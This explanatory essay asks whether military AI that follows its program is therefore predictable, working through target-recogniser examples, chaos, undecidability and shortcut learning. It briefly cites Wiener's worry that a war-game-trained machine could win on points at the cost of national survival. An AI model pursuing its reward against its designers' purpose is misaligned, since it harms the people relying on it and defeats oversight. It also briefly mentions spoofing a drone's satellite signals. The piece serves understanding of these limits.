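# Whether Military AI Does Only What It Is Programmed to Do, and Whether That Makes It Predictable

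## What it means to say that a machine only follows its program

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in drone footage, rank threats to a ship, guide missiles and advise commanders. Some of this software controls force directly. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons already exist, and most are technically simple. A 2017 study found 49 of them, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Many of these weapons are air defences that fire when an incoming object is moving within a certain range of speeds and along a certain path.

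Arguments about military AI often start from the fact that a machine does only what its program makes it do. Ada Lovelace wrote something close to this in 1843, about a computer that nobody had yet built. People then conclude that the machine has no will of its own, that the people behind it are responsible for what it does, and sometimes that those people can know in advance what it will do. These conclusions need separate support, because "the program determined this output", "someone could have predicted it" and "someone is responsible for it" are different claims, and any of them can be true when another is false.

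### Marks's position

Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University in Texas, wrote in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020) that computer programs follow their instructions "and nothing more", and that the morality of using lethal AI lies with the programmer and the end user. The book is a position paper for a centre at the Discovery Institute that takes human exceptionalism as its premise, and in it Marks argues that the United States must keep developing lethal AI. He is more guarded about machines than the title suggests. He holds that machines are not creative, that responsibility lies with people, that surprises are unavoidable, and that a person should supervise wherever possible.

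Marks holds that a program will never originate anything, understand what it processes or write AI better than itself. He means this as an answer to fears of runaway superhuman machines. In a podcast of the same year, Mind Matters' *AI Is Not Nearly Smart Enough to Morph Into the Terminator*, he pointed to tests with ambiguous sentences, which programs got right only about half the time. Such examples are now out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, leading systems write working software from simple prompts and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do. But the rest of Marks's position does not depend on this claim, because a program that produced a brilliant and entirely new plan of attack would still have carried out only its own steps.

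In discussing responsibility, Marks compares AI to a toaster, which makes toast on the kitchen counter and kills if someone throws it into an occupied bath. He also considers the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. If software controls the lever, Marks holds the programmer who wrote the code responsible for the result. But he adds that good programmers also get unexpected results, and he calls such a result an accident when neither carelessness nor stupidity explains it.

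Marks is just as firm that surprises will come. If a self-driving car classifies a windblown plastic bag as a deer and swerves, programmers can correct that mistake, but another that nobody thought of will follow. As a system's complexity grows linearly, the number of contingencies it may meet can grow exponentially. For example, ten independent yes-or-no conditions combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. Marks therefore wants a human check on lethal AI "when at all possible." The exceptions he lists are drone swarms that must react to each other within milliseconds, jammed radio links, and caves and deep water where signals do not carry. Even in those cases, he says, people decide whether to grant the autonomy.

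Marks does not infer from this that a programmed weapon is predictable. In the 2022 Mind Matters interview *Robert J. Marks*, he told the podcaster Gretchen Huizinga that the design engineer must use testing and expert knowledge to establish whether an AI "does what it was designed to do and no more". The wording resembles his 2020 sentence, but the meaning is different. Every program carries out only its own steps, but those steps may be faulty, so engineers can fail to build a weapon that does what they meant and no more.

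Other writers come closer to inferring that a programmed machine is predictable. Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025), an article on a Hungarian site, argues that a person still determines a weapon's behaviour when no operator intervenes, because people set the task and a control system then steers the machine towards the behaviour the operator chose. The ICRC does make the inference, but only for software that consists of written rules. It says that the output of such software for a given input is generally predictable, but that the consequences of acting on that output may not be.

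### Coded systems and learned systems

A program is a list of steps that a computer carries out, such as fetching a number, multiplying it by another, comparing the product with a third, and jumping to step 40 if the product is larger. The connection between those steps and tanks or lorries depends on how people built the system.

In a hypothetical case, a drone has a target recogniser, software that marks military vehicles in camera images. A civilian lorry leaves a blocked road and drives across a dusty field, and the recogniser marks it as a tank.

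The recogniser might be a coded system, which follows rules that people wrote and has learned nothing from data. Suppose a programmer, assuming that lorries keep to roads, wrote a rule that labels a vehicle as a tank if it is longer than six metres and moving off the road. This rule is an instruction in the strict sense, because a person wrote it and it specifies what the system must do in a given case. If the system mistakes a lorry for a tank, anyone with the source code can find the line that produced the mistake. Marks describes how a programmer notices something odd, rereads the code and sees that the machine did exactly what the programmer had told it to do.

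Most image recognisers today are learned systems. Training on data, or trial and error, sets the numbers inside them, called weights, that determine how they respond to an input. Usually the system is a neural network, in which the image passes through layers of connected nodes and each weight is the strength of a connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers of an image network may come to respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper layers to complex patterns such as faces, though nobody codes those features by hand.

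A toy recogniser with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let *barrel* be 1 if the image contains a long thin shape like a gun barrel and 0 if it does not, and let *dust* be 1 if the ground is dusty and 0 if it is not. The program computes

score = a × barrel + b × dust + c

and turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). If p is above 0.5, the recogniser marks a tank. The weights are a, b and c. Training starts them at arbitrary values and then runs through photographs that people have labelled, 1 for a tank and 0 for a lorry. After each photograph the program changes every weight by a small step in proportion to (label − p) times the input that belongs to that weight (for c, which has no input, it uses 1). Over many rounds p moves towards the labels. How closely it matches them is the training objective, the measurable score that training raises or lowers, standing in for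 what the designers want.

Suppose that the army photographed its tanks on a dusty training ground and its lorries on tarmac. Foliage hides the barrel in some tank pictures, but the dust is always there, so training raises both a and b, and raises b more. It might end at a = 2, b = 3 and c = −2. A tank on the training ground with its barrel showing then scores 3, so p is 0.95. A lorry on tarmac scores −2, and p is 0.12. The lorry in the dusty field scores 1, so p is 0.73 and the recogniser labels it a tank. Marks cites a network of this type that sorted wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

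Training also involves chance. In a real network, with millions of weights or more, a generator of random-looking numbers usually sets the starting weights and the order of the photographs. The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, or of running a model afterwards. If the engineers change only the seed and train again, they get different weights and perhaps a different answer about the lorry.

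Developers most often build a recogniser by training it on labelled examples, as here. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, needs no labelled photographs. The developers define a reward, such as points for a simulated drone that reaches a tank without crossing enemy radar. The training program then tries out courses of action repeatedly and makes the ones that earn points more likely to be chosen again. The ICRC compares the process to a drop of water that lands on an unknown mountain. You can say that it will end up in the lake below, but not by what route.

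Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text to give a high probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. They then train the models further on examples of good answers and by trial and error. In use, the model produces text piece by piece, often with a random draw among the likely continuations. A user can write an instruction such as "never describe a civilian vehicle as a target" at the top of a request, but the model processes it as one more input. Its effect on the output depends on how the weights respond to it, whereas the line about six metres in the coded recogniser determines the result by itself.

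### Three senses of "determined"

Did the programmers determine that the lorry would come out as a tank? The answer depends on which of three things the question means.

An output is determined in the causal sense if the program, the weights, the input and the machine's state together fix it. Machine state means the contents of memory, the current seed and anything else inside the hardware that affects the calculation. Both recognisers' outputs are determined in this sense, and learned systems are generally as determined as coded ones. The 0.73 follows by arithmetic from the weights and the image, and no step in the calculation depends on a will of the machine's own.

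The instruction sense is stricter, requiring that someone wrote a rule that dictates this output. The coded recogniser meets this requirement because its code contains the line about six metres. The learned recogniser does not, because people wrote the formula for the score, the procedure for changing the weights and the cut-off at 0.5, but none of these connects dust with tanks. Whoever wrote the training procedure helped cause the weight b = 3, which came from people's choices and the contents of the photographs, but nobody could read that weight off the training code. The ICRC makes the same point about machine learning in general, saying that developers do not specify with rules how such a system functions, and that neither they nor the users know what it has learned.

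In the intention sense, an output is determined if it is what the designers wanted. Neither recogniser's output was determined in this sense, because nobody wanted the lorry marked. Conversely, the designers can get what they wanted without anyone having written a rule for it, as when the learned recogniser correctly marks a new model of tank that appeared in none of the training photographs.

Marks's claim that machines do what they are programmed to do "and nothing more" is therefore true of every program in the causal sense. If it means that machines follow written rules, it is true of coded systems but not of the particular outputs of learned ones. If it means that machines do only what their designers want, it is false, as Marks himself says. It is a mistake to infer from the causal sense that a machine will do what its designers intended. Filler (2026) distinguishes causes from intentions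 in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US defence institute, writing that a system can function exactly as designed and still do unjustified harm once the assumptions behind the design no longer match reality.

### Who supplies the inputs

People other than programmers also shape what the system does. In the case of the lorry, data collectors chose the dusty training ground. Labellers entered "tank" or "lorry" for each photograph, and their mistakes shaped the weights in the same way as their correct answers. A commander decided where and when the drone would fly. Filler attributes much of the real control over an autonomous system to commanders, because they authorise it to engage certain categories of target within set parameters. The cut-off is one such parameter. If it had been 0.9 instead of 0.5, the system would not have marked the lorry, whose p was 0.73. An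 operator launched the drone and, if the system allowed supervision, could reject the mark.

The enemy supplies inputs too. Marks mentions the dummy tanks the Allies used to fool German reconnaissance in the Second World War, and the Hong Kong protesters who shone pocket lasers into facial-recognition cameras. An opponent who found out about the dust could park real tanks on tarmac and cover their barrels, and the toy recogniser would give them −2, the same score as an ordinary lorry. The environment supplies the other inputs, such as the blocked road and the dry weather, which nobody on the drone's side chose.

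Several of these inputs arrive only after training and testing are over. Engineers call it distribution shift when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which they trained or tested it. Such a shift breaks the assumption that past experience is a guide to cases not yet seen, which Marks calls "AI ergodicity". He remarks that a network trained on caterpillars is of little use for tracking the butterflies. In war, the other side will try to break this assumption.

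Sparrow (2007) asked in *Killer Robots* who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Having so many contributors makes that question harder to answer, and some writers claim there is a "responsibility gap", a wrong for which no person can fairly be blamed.

### Deterministic and predictable

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its program, weights, input and machine state are the same. Whether it is deterministic does not depend on what an observer knows about it. A deterministic system's behaviour can still change over time. The ICRC notes that some systems keep learning after deployment. Such a system may treat the same image differently next week because its weights have changed.

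Predictability, by contrast, depends on who is predicting. A system is predictable when a specified person can say in advance, to a specified accuracy, what it will do in specified conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster can reach with a fixed amount of data, memory and computing power. What the forecaster knows also matters. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%, so the average would not help a passenger choose between them. The performance of one depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell when to trust it. For two of the others, a simple forecaster can infer little from either the bends or the fog.

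Whether a landmine is predictable depends on which conditions are stated. Marks treats it as the model of an autonomous weapon that people understand, because its action is simple, those who plant it know what it does, and it needs little testing. The ICRC uses it as an example of extreme unpredictability, because nobody knows who will step on it, or when. Both are right, because they mean different things by predictability. Marks is predicting what the mine does under a given weight, which the ICRC calls predictability in the narrow sense, or knowledge of the process. The ICRC's broad sense is knowledge of the outcome. Landmines are unpredictable in this sense, and anti-personnel mines have maimed civilians whom no one had in mind.

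In the lorry example, too, predictability depends on what a person knows. An engineer who has the weights and the image can compute the recogniser's output of 0.73 before the drone does. The commander who approved the flight that morning didn't have the image or any reason to think about dust, and so couldn't predict the output that mattered, even though the recogniser was fully deterministic.

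## Why a fixed program can still be unpredictable

The commander in the lorry example lacked a fact about the scene. Perhaps somebody with the code, the weights, the image and enough time could always predict what a program will do. People have argued about this since before working computers existed. Some of the disagreement in the best-known exchanges arose because the participants meant different things by saying that a machine does only what people put into it.

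### From Lovelace to Samuel

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In her 1843 notes, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In the preceding note, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as the series of operations was known. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in its orbit, but their results disagreed on whether 14 of them were positive or negative and matched exactly for only 101. Lovelace expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation.

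Lovelace thought that people's instructions would determine the Analytical Engine's outputs, since people would order every operation on punched cards. She also thought the engine would be valuable because people did not know those outputs in advance, and her famous remark does not imply that they could predict them.

Turing (1950) considered a variant of the remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and explained that this was because he had not calculated enough or had calculated in a hurry. He blamed the opposite view on the false assumption that when a fact comes before the mind, all its consequences come with it. Someone who knows the rules of chess and the position of the pieces has all the information that determines the result under perfect play, but usually doesn't know what that result is.

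Turing had a better example than the surprises he described, which show more about his careless calculations than about machines. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Collecting all 10^16 replies at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years, but someone who had the program could work out any reply from it. An enemy studying a weapon, or an operator who has never seen its code, can only observe what it does, like someone who has only the program's replies.

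Turing also distinguished "rules of conduct", such as stopping at a red light, from "laws of behaviour", such as the fact that a man squeaks if you pinch him. This is close to the distinction between the instruction sense and the causal sense. Laws of behaviour can govern everything a man does even if he has no complete set of rules of conduct, and much the same is true of a learned system. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would know little about what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

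Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought military stakes into the debate in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. His main argument was that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but not necessarily in much less time than the machine takes to run, and by then their criticism may be useless.

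Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). They scored each possible move by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener thought that armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a push-button war. The machines would have to train on war games, because gathering enough experience from real wars of this kind would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

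Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*) and that, apart from rare malfunctions, it puts out only what has been put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

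Samuel is right in the causal sense if what people "put in" includes the games from which the program learned. If it includes only rules that people wrote, he is wrong about the weights, because he wrote the procedure for adjusting them, not the values it produced. His talk of "subsidiary" intentions can also lead to the fallacy Turing described, because a programmer can supply all the premises and rules of derivation without seeing the conclusions. Samuel had done so, and his program learned from its wins and losses and, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, began beating him quite early. If he could have foreseen its replies, he could have steered the games away from them.

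Samuel's argument therefore counts against a machine having a will of its own, but the danger Wiener described does not require one, so both men could be right. Wiener worried about the intention sense, in which the score people give a machine can differ from their purpose, and about people having too little time to notice the difference. Neither man settled how much it would help to calculate more carefully, which depends on the program.

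### Small errors that grow

A simple program starts with a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. The rule involves no chance and fits on one line of code. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943.

Suppose the true starting value was 0.3 and an instrument measured it as 0.300000001, an error of one billionth. The two sequences differ by less than a millionth after 10 steps and by about 0.0005 after 20. After 30 steps the forecast is useless, because one sequence is at 0.950 and the other at 0.342.

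A little trigonometry shows why. If x = sin²θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so every step doubles the angle and doubles any error in it. Thirty doublings multiply the error by 2^30, which is 1,073,741,824. An instrument a thousand times more accurate would buy only ten more steps, because ten doublings use up a factor of about a thousand.

Rounding inside the computer has the same effect. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and after 50 or 60 steps the doubling makes an error in the last digit as large as the numbers themselves. The formulas 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x² are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds them differently. If two engineers each program one version, their programs will eventually produce unrelated numbers, even though both are deterministic.

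Some things about the sequence remain predictable. From almost any starting value, about a fifth of its steps are above 0.9 in the long run. So a forecaster can give that frequency accurately without being able to say whether step 60 will be above 0.9. The frequency might be enough for someone planning for thousands of cases, but a commander usually has to decide about a single case.

Many programs do the opposite and shrink errors. If the rule is to replace x with x/2 + 0.2, every step halves the error, and 30 steps reduce an error of 1 to about a billionth. Engineers design guidance systems to do this, so that a missile pushed off course by a gust returns to its course. Unpredictability arises when outputs feed back into inputs and nothing damps the differences. Marks's two fighting drone swarms might be such a case, since every drone reacts to the others within milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds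 a round, 30 rounds take less than a third of a second. A swarm's design determines whether it amplifies or damps small differences, and its builders would have to find out which it does.

A cut-off can turn a small difference into a large one in a single step. The tank recogniser labels an image a lorry at p = 0.499 and a tank at p = 0.501. Marks mentions research in which changing one pixel fooled some deep image networks.

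### Cases that multiply

Prediction can also fail because there are too many cases, even if each one is easy to predict. Marks warns that contingencies can grow exponentially. Suppose a weapon has ten subsystems, each of which can be in one of four states (its radar, for example, might be working, degraded, jammed or off). If only one subsystem matters at a time, there are 10 × 4 = 40 cases to consider, but if the weapon's behaviour depends on the combination of all ten states, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576.

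At one test a minute, day and night, the 40 cases take 40 minutes to test and the million cases take two years. Adding an eleventh subsystem lengthens the first set of tests by four minutes and the second by six years.

Marks concludes that weapons with narrow missions are easier to scrutinise, and that a weapon with several tasks should combine them "disjunctively", doing one or another, rather than "conjunctively", with all of them acting together. He cites the Aegis system, which US warships use to track targets and guide weapons to them, as a highly complex system that is disjunctive because its operators choose among many narrow actions.

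The word "can" in his claim matters because the growth depends on how many subsystems interact at once. If trouble arises only from pairs, ten subsystems form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 in total. One test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. But the engineers may not know which interactions matter. Subsystems that look separate on a diagram can share a power supply or a clock, so a fault in one can affect the others.

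A system can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be predictable. A pocket calculator that multiplies two eight-digit numbers has about 10^16 possible inputs. Nobody has tried them all, but people still know what it will show because they know the rule for multiplication and engineers can check that the circuit follows it. When there are too many cases to list, anyone predicting what a system will do has to reason about its program instead.

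### What no general checker can do

An army might therefore want software that can check whether any given program will ever do something forbidden. The simplest version of this task is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. No algorithm does this correctly for every program and every input. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014), a paper on lethal autonomous weapons, gives a short proof.

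Suppose a checker H could always determine correctly whether a program will stop on a given input. We could then use H to build a program R, which takes a program's code as input and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. R then does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When R is run on its own code, H's output is wrong in either case, so no checker can always be right.

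Running the program and waiting can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever. A program still running after a year might stop the next day.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from stopping to nearly everything else people might want to know about what a program does. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is issuing the command FIRE for at least one input. If a checker could always tell whether a program has this property, it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program B stops on an input y, someone could write a new program that runs B on y, discards the result, and then issues FIRE. The new program issues FIRE if B stops and never does if B doesn't,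 so checking it for FIRE would show whether B stops. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

Marks cites Rice when he writes that programs cannot perform sweeping analyses of other programs, and he concludes that people will remain responsible for testing. But Rice's theorem gives people no advantage, because an engineer who works through a fixed checklist is carrying out an algorithm and faces the same limit. Englert and colleagues make no claim about what a human inspector could do.

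Englert and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if weapon software never loops endlessly and always finishes promptly. Their construction takes a program B and an input y and builds a new program. Given an input n symbols long, the new program simulates the first n steps of B's run on y. If B has stopped by then, the new program jumps to a special line, which might be the line that fires. Otherwise it ends. Every run finishes in time roughly proportional to the length of the input, yet some input reaches the special line if and only if B eventually stops. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for all programs that always finish this quickly, whether a given line will ever run.

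They illustrate this with a story. An engineer whose loyalty is in doubt delivers the control software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. In a military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their autopilot software and attack any convoy under malicious control. Each case has a right answer, and the robot has all the information that determines it, but no program can judge every such case correctly.

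Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, and they support calls to ban them. Their mathematics supports less than that, because it concerns a machine that must judge any program it might be given, and most weapons never judge software at all. It also concerns the worst case. They accept that the bad cases may be rare and artificial, and note that "most programs" is surprisingly hard to define. Particular programs are often easy to analyse. For example, a program with no loops or backward jumps stops when it reaches its last line.

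Real computers also have finite memories, whereas the theorems assume unlimited memory. A machine with N bits of memory can be in at most 2^N states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. Watching it for more than 2^N steps therefore shows whether it will ever stop, so the halting problem for such a machine is decidable in principle. This is little help in practice, because even a thousand bits, enough for about two lines of text, allow 2^1000 states, a number with 302 digits.

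Englert and colleagues worry that a government might excuse an unlawful attack as a provably unavoidable exception. That would misuse the theorem, which does not show that any particular attack was unforeseeable.

### Outputs that only a run can reveal

Even if a program is certain to stop, the forecaster knows its exact starting point, and only one input matters, there may be no quicker way to learn the output than to carry out the program's steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility.

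Some long calculations have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million performs about a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 almost immediately. The rule 4x(1 − x) has a shortcut too. If the starting value is sin²(θ), the thirtieth value is sin²(2^30 × θ), which can be calculated without the 29 before it. Forecasts of that rule fail because the starting value isn't known accurately enough. An irreducible calculation has no such formula, so its result can be hard to forecast even when the starting value is known exactly.

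An argument like the one about halting, with a time limit added, shows that no forecaster can have a shortcut for every program. Suppose that a forecasting program F could always give the answer of any yes-or-no program in a hundredth of the steps that the program takes. A program G, which has a copy of its own code, runs F to forecast G's own answer. G allows F a million steps, waits until they are up, and then gives the opposite answer. Including the work of counting steps, G might need ten million steps in all. F must then finish within 100,000 steps, well within the million allowed, so G has the forecast in time to contradict it, which makes F wrong about G.

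G is as contrived as R, and it is usually much harder to prove that a useful program has no shortcut. But engineers often know of no shortcut, and then they can forecast the program's output exactly only by running a copy first, which requires the same input and enough time. Suppose a targeting program takes a tenth of a second to process an image. A copy on the same kind of computer takes just as long, so if both receive the image at once, the forecast arrives together with the decision. A faster computer would deliver the forecast less than a tenth of a second early, and a human supervisor could hardly use so little time. The engineers could run the copy in advance on last week's images, but this would show only what the program does with those images, not what it will do with new ones.

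Wiener had this situation in mind when he wrote about how long understanding takes. A working off switch does not help someone who learns too late that they needed to press it. Wiener compared the human controller to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

### How far design can restore predictability

The best reply is that none of these difficulties affects every program, so engineers can choose programs that avoid them. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar approach for intelligent machines in general. Before approval, the producer would have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

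A weapons authority can refuse any software that comes without a proof that it is harmless. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because checking a finished proof is mechanical. Finding the proof may be hard, but that is the producer's problem. The authority will also refuse some harmless programs, but it might reasonably consider that acceptable.

Other restrictions deal with the other difficulties. If a loop may run at most 100 times and each pass takes at most 50 steps, it ends within 5,000 steps. Control rules that damp errors keep small differences from growing, and subsystems that cannot affect each other keep the number of cases near 40 instead of a million. The use of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail, can be limited too. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, they are safe for choosing among acceptable solutions, or for speeding up a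 search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. By that standard, a drone could use a heuristic to choose among routes that all avoid a hospital, but not to decide whether a building is a hospital.

Restrictions can make a useful forecast possible even when part of the system stays unpredictable. Suppose the drone with the tank recogniser also has a coded guard that passes on a command to fire only if the reported position is inside a certain ten-kilometre square and the clock shows a time before noon. If every command to fire has to go through the guard, engineers can prove, without knowing anything about the recogniser's weights, that none of its outputs will make the drone fire while the reported position is outside the square or the clock shows noon or later. The commander can then reliably predict the limits of the drone's behaviour, but not what it will do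 within them.

However, the lorry is in a field inside the square and the time is 11 a.m., so the guard allows the attack, and the proof is still correct.

To prevent that attack, the specification would need a rule against firing at civilian lorries that defines them by the brightness of pixels, since that is all the program receives from the camera. If anyone could write such a definition, the army would not have needed to train a recogniser. Engineers can prove some properties of particular neural networks, but only those they can state in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The position check has a similar weakness because it tests only the reported position. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals can make it fire outside the square without breaking any rule in its code. Weapons without learned components have also gone wrong in service because their written rules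 did not fit the situations that arose.

Designing for predictability therefore works best where people can specify exactly what they want in terms the machine can measure, such as a boundary, a time limit or a maximum number of shots. Armed forces turn to learned systems largely for tasks that nobody can specify this way, such as recognising a tank.

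## Experiments on what trained systems learn beyond their instructions

An army that trains a recognition system gives it examples instead of a specification, and several different rules usually fit the same examples. Experiments can show which rule the system learns and whether anyone could have predicted it.

### One data set, two recognisers

A calculation by hand shows the problem. This recogniser is even simpler than the one that mistook the lorry in the dusty field, because it has no constant and does not convert its score into a probability:

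score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Here x1 is 1 if the image shows a gun barrel, x2 is 1 if the background is desert, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training photographs, every tank stands in the desert with its barrel showing, and every lorry stands on tarmac. The target score is 1 for a tank and 0 for a lorry. In use, the system marks an image as a tank when the score is above 0.5.

The lorry photographs have no effect on training, because both inputs are 0 and the score is already 0 whatever the weights are. For a tank photograph the error is 1 − (w1 + w2). As before, training changes each weight in proportion to the error times its input. Both inputs are 1, so both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same throughout training.

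Suppose the random seed starts the weights at (0.4, −0.4). They add up to 0, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 to each weight, which gives (0.5, −0.3) and an error of 0.8. The second step adds 0.08 to each. The steps shrink along with the error, and the weights settle at (0.9, 0.1). If another seed starts them at (−0.4, 0.4), they settle at (0.1, 0.9).

| | Seed A | Seed B |
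|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (barrel, desert) | (0.4, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Final weights | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Score for a tank in the desert | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for a civilian lorry in the desert | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score for a tank on tarmac | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two recognisers were trained with the same code and data, and only the random seed differed. Both label every training photograph correctly, and they will do the same with any new photograph of the same kind. But when a civilian lorry drives into the desert, one labels it a lorry and the other labels it a tank.

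In the earlier example, dust matched the labels better than the barrel did, so any training run would have relied on dust. Here the two features match the labels equally well, so the seed determines how the model weights them. Adding photographs of a lorry in the desert, labelled 0, would push w2 down to 0, so w1 would have to rise to 1 with either seed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data but may behave very differently elsewhere. One of their simplest examples is a model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease passes between people and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If β is 0.5 and D is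 5, the rate is 0.3 a day. It is also 0.3 if β is 0.4 and D is 10, so early case counts fit both. Yet at the peak, about 23% of the population has the disease if D is 5 and about 40% if D is 10. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, their forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting values they used for the fit.

They then trained 50 copies of a standard image network, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. The effect was milder than in the two-feature example, because all 50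 copies did badly on pixelated images and the seed only changed how badly.

Their language experiment is more like the example of the two recognisers. They trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They also tested whether the versions linked professions with men or women, and the correlation between these links and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions had come to rely on gender much more than others, which the ordinary test did not show.

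### Shortcuts in military images

Shortcut learning is when a network relies on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but isn't what people had in mind. Marks's example is the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues built in this flaw deliberately, though Marks writes that the network "was found" to do this, which suggests it was a surprise. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted to find out whether people would notice that the classifier was bad. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted it at first. After seeing which parts of the images had produced its answers, only 3 did. The example shows that training can turn a pattern in the pictures into a rule that nobody wrote, but not how often this happens by accident.

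The same paper gives a better example of an accident. A classifier that sorted online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity scored 94.0% on the usual test, but 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. The messages contained clues such as author names, which are no help on a website. After the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on the usual test and rose to 69.0% on the websites.

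Military images have the same problem. Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground day or night and in any weather, and researchers have tested recognisers for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of these images showing ten types of military vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR that identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the middle got 98.5%, so either part alone is enough for a high score.

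This does not prove that a network given the whole picture uses the ground. Showing that requires training a network on whole pictures and then testing it with the ground removed. Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues that did this, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

Shaya also used a newer set of radar images showing 40 models of civilian vehicle in several settings. A network trained on two simple settings scored 96.8% on other images from those settings but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland sites. Cropping the images closely around the vehicle raised the second score to 30.8%, so the background accounts for only 8 of the 74 points lost. The three random seeds gave nearly the same results, so the failure came mainly from the data rather than the network's random starting point.

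Shaya trained a network to recognise vehicles from one radar angle, then tested it at an angle 45 degrees away, where it was right 22.4% of the time. Shaya next added training images at the new angle for most types of vehicle. Accuracy on the few types left out fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to the types it had seen at that angle. This result would be hard to guess from the training plan. An army that improved its image library for most vehicles could make recognition of the rest worse, even though no one had written a rule to do so.

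Engineers can often repair a shortcut once they know about it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a test on artificial pictures of four types of civilian car, in which certain groups of types appeared with certain groups of backgrounds. Most standard training methods failed almost completely when the pairings changed. Methods that first separated the vehicle from its background did well, but engineers have to suspect the background before they would think to use them.

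### Rewards with loopholes

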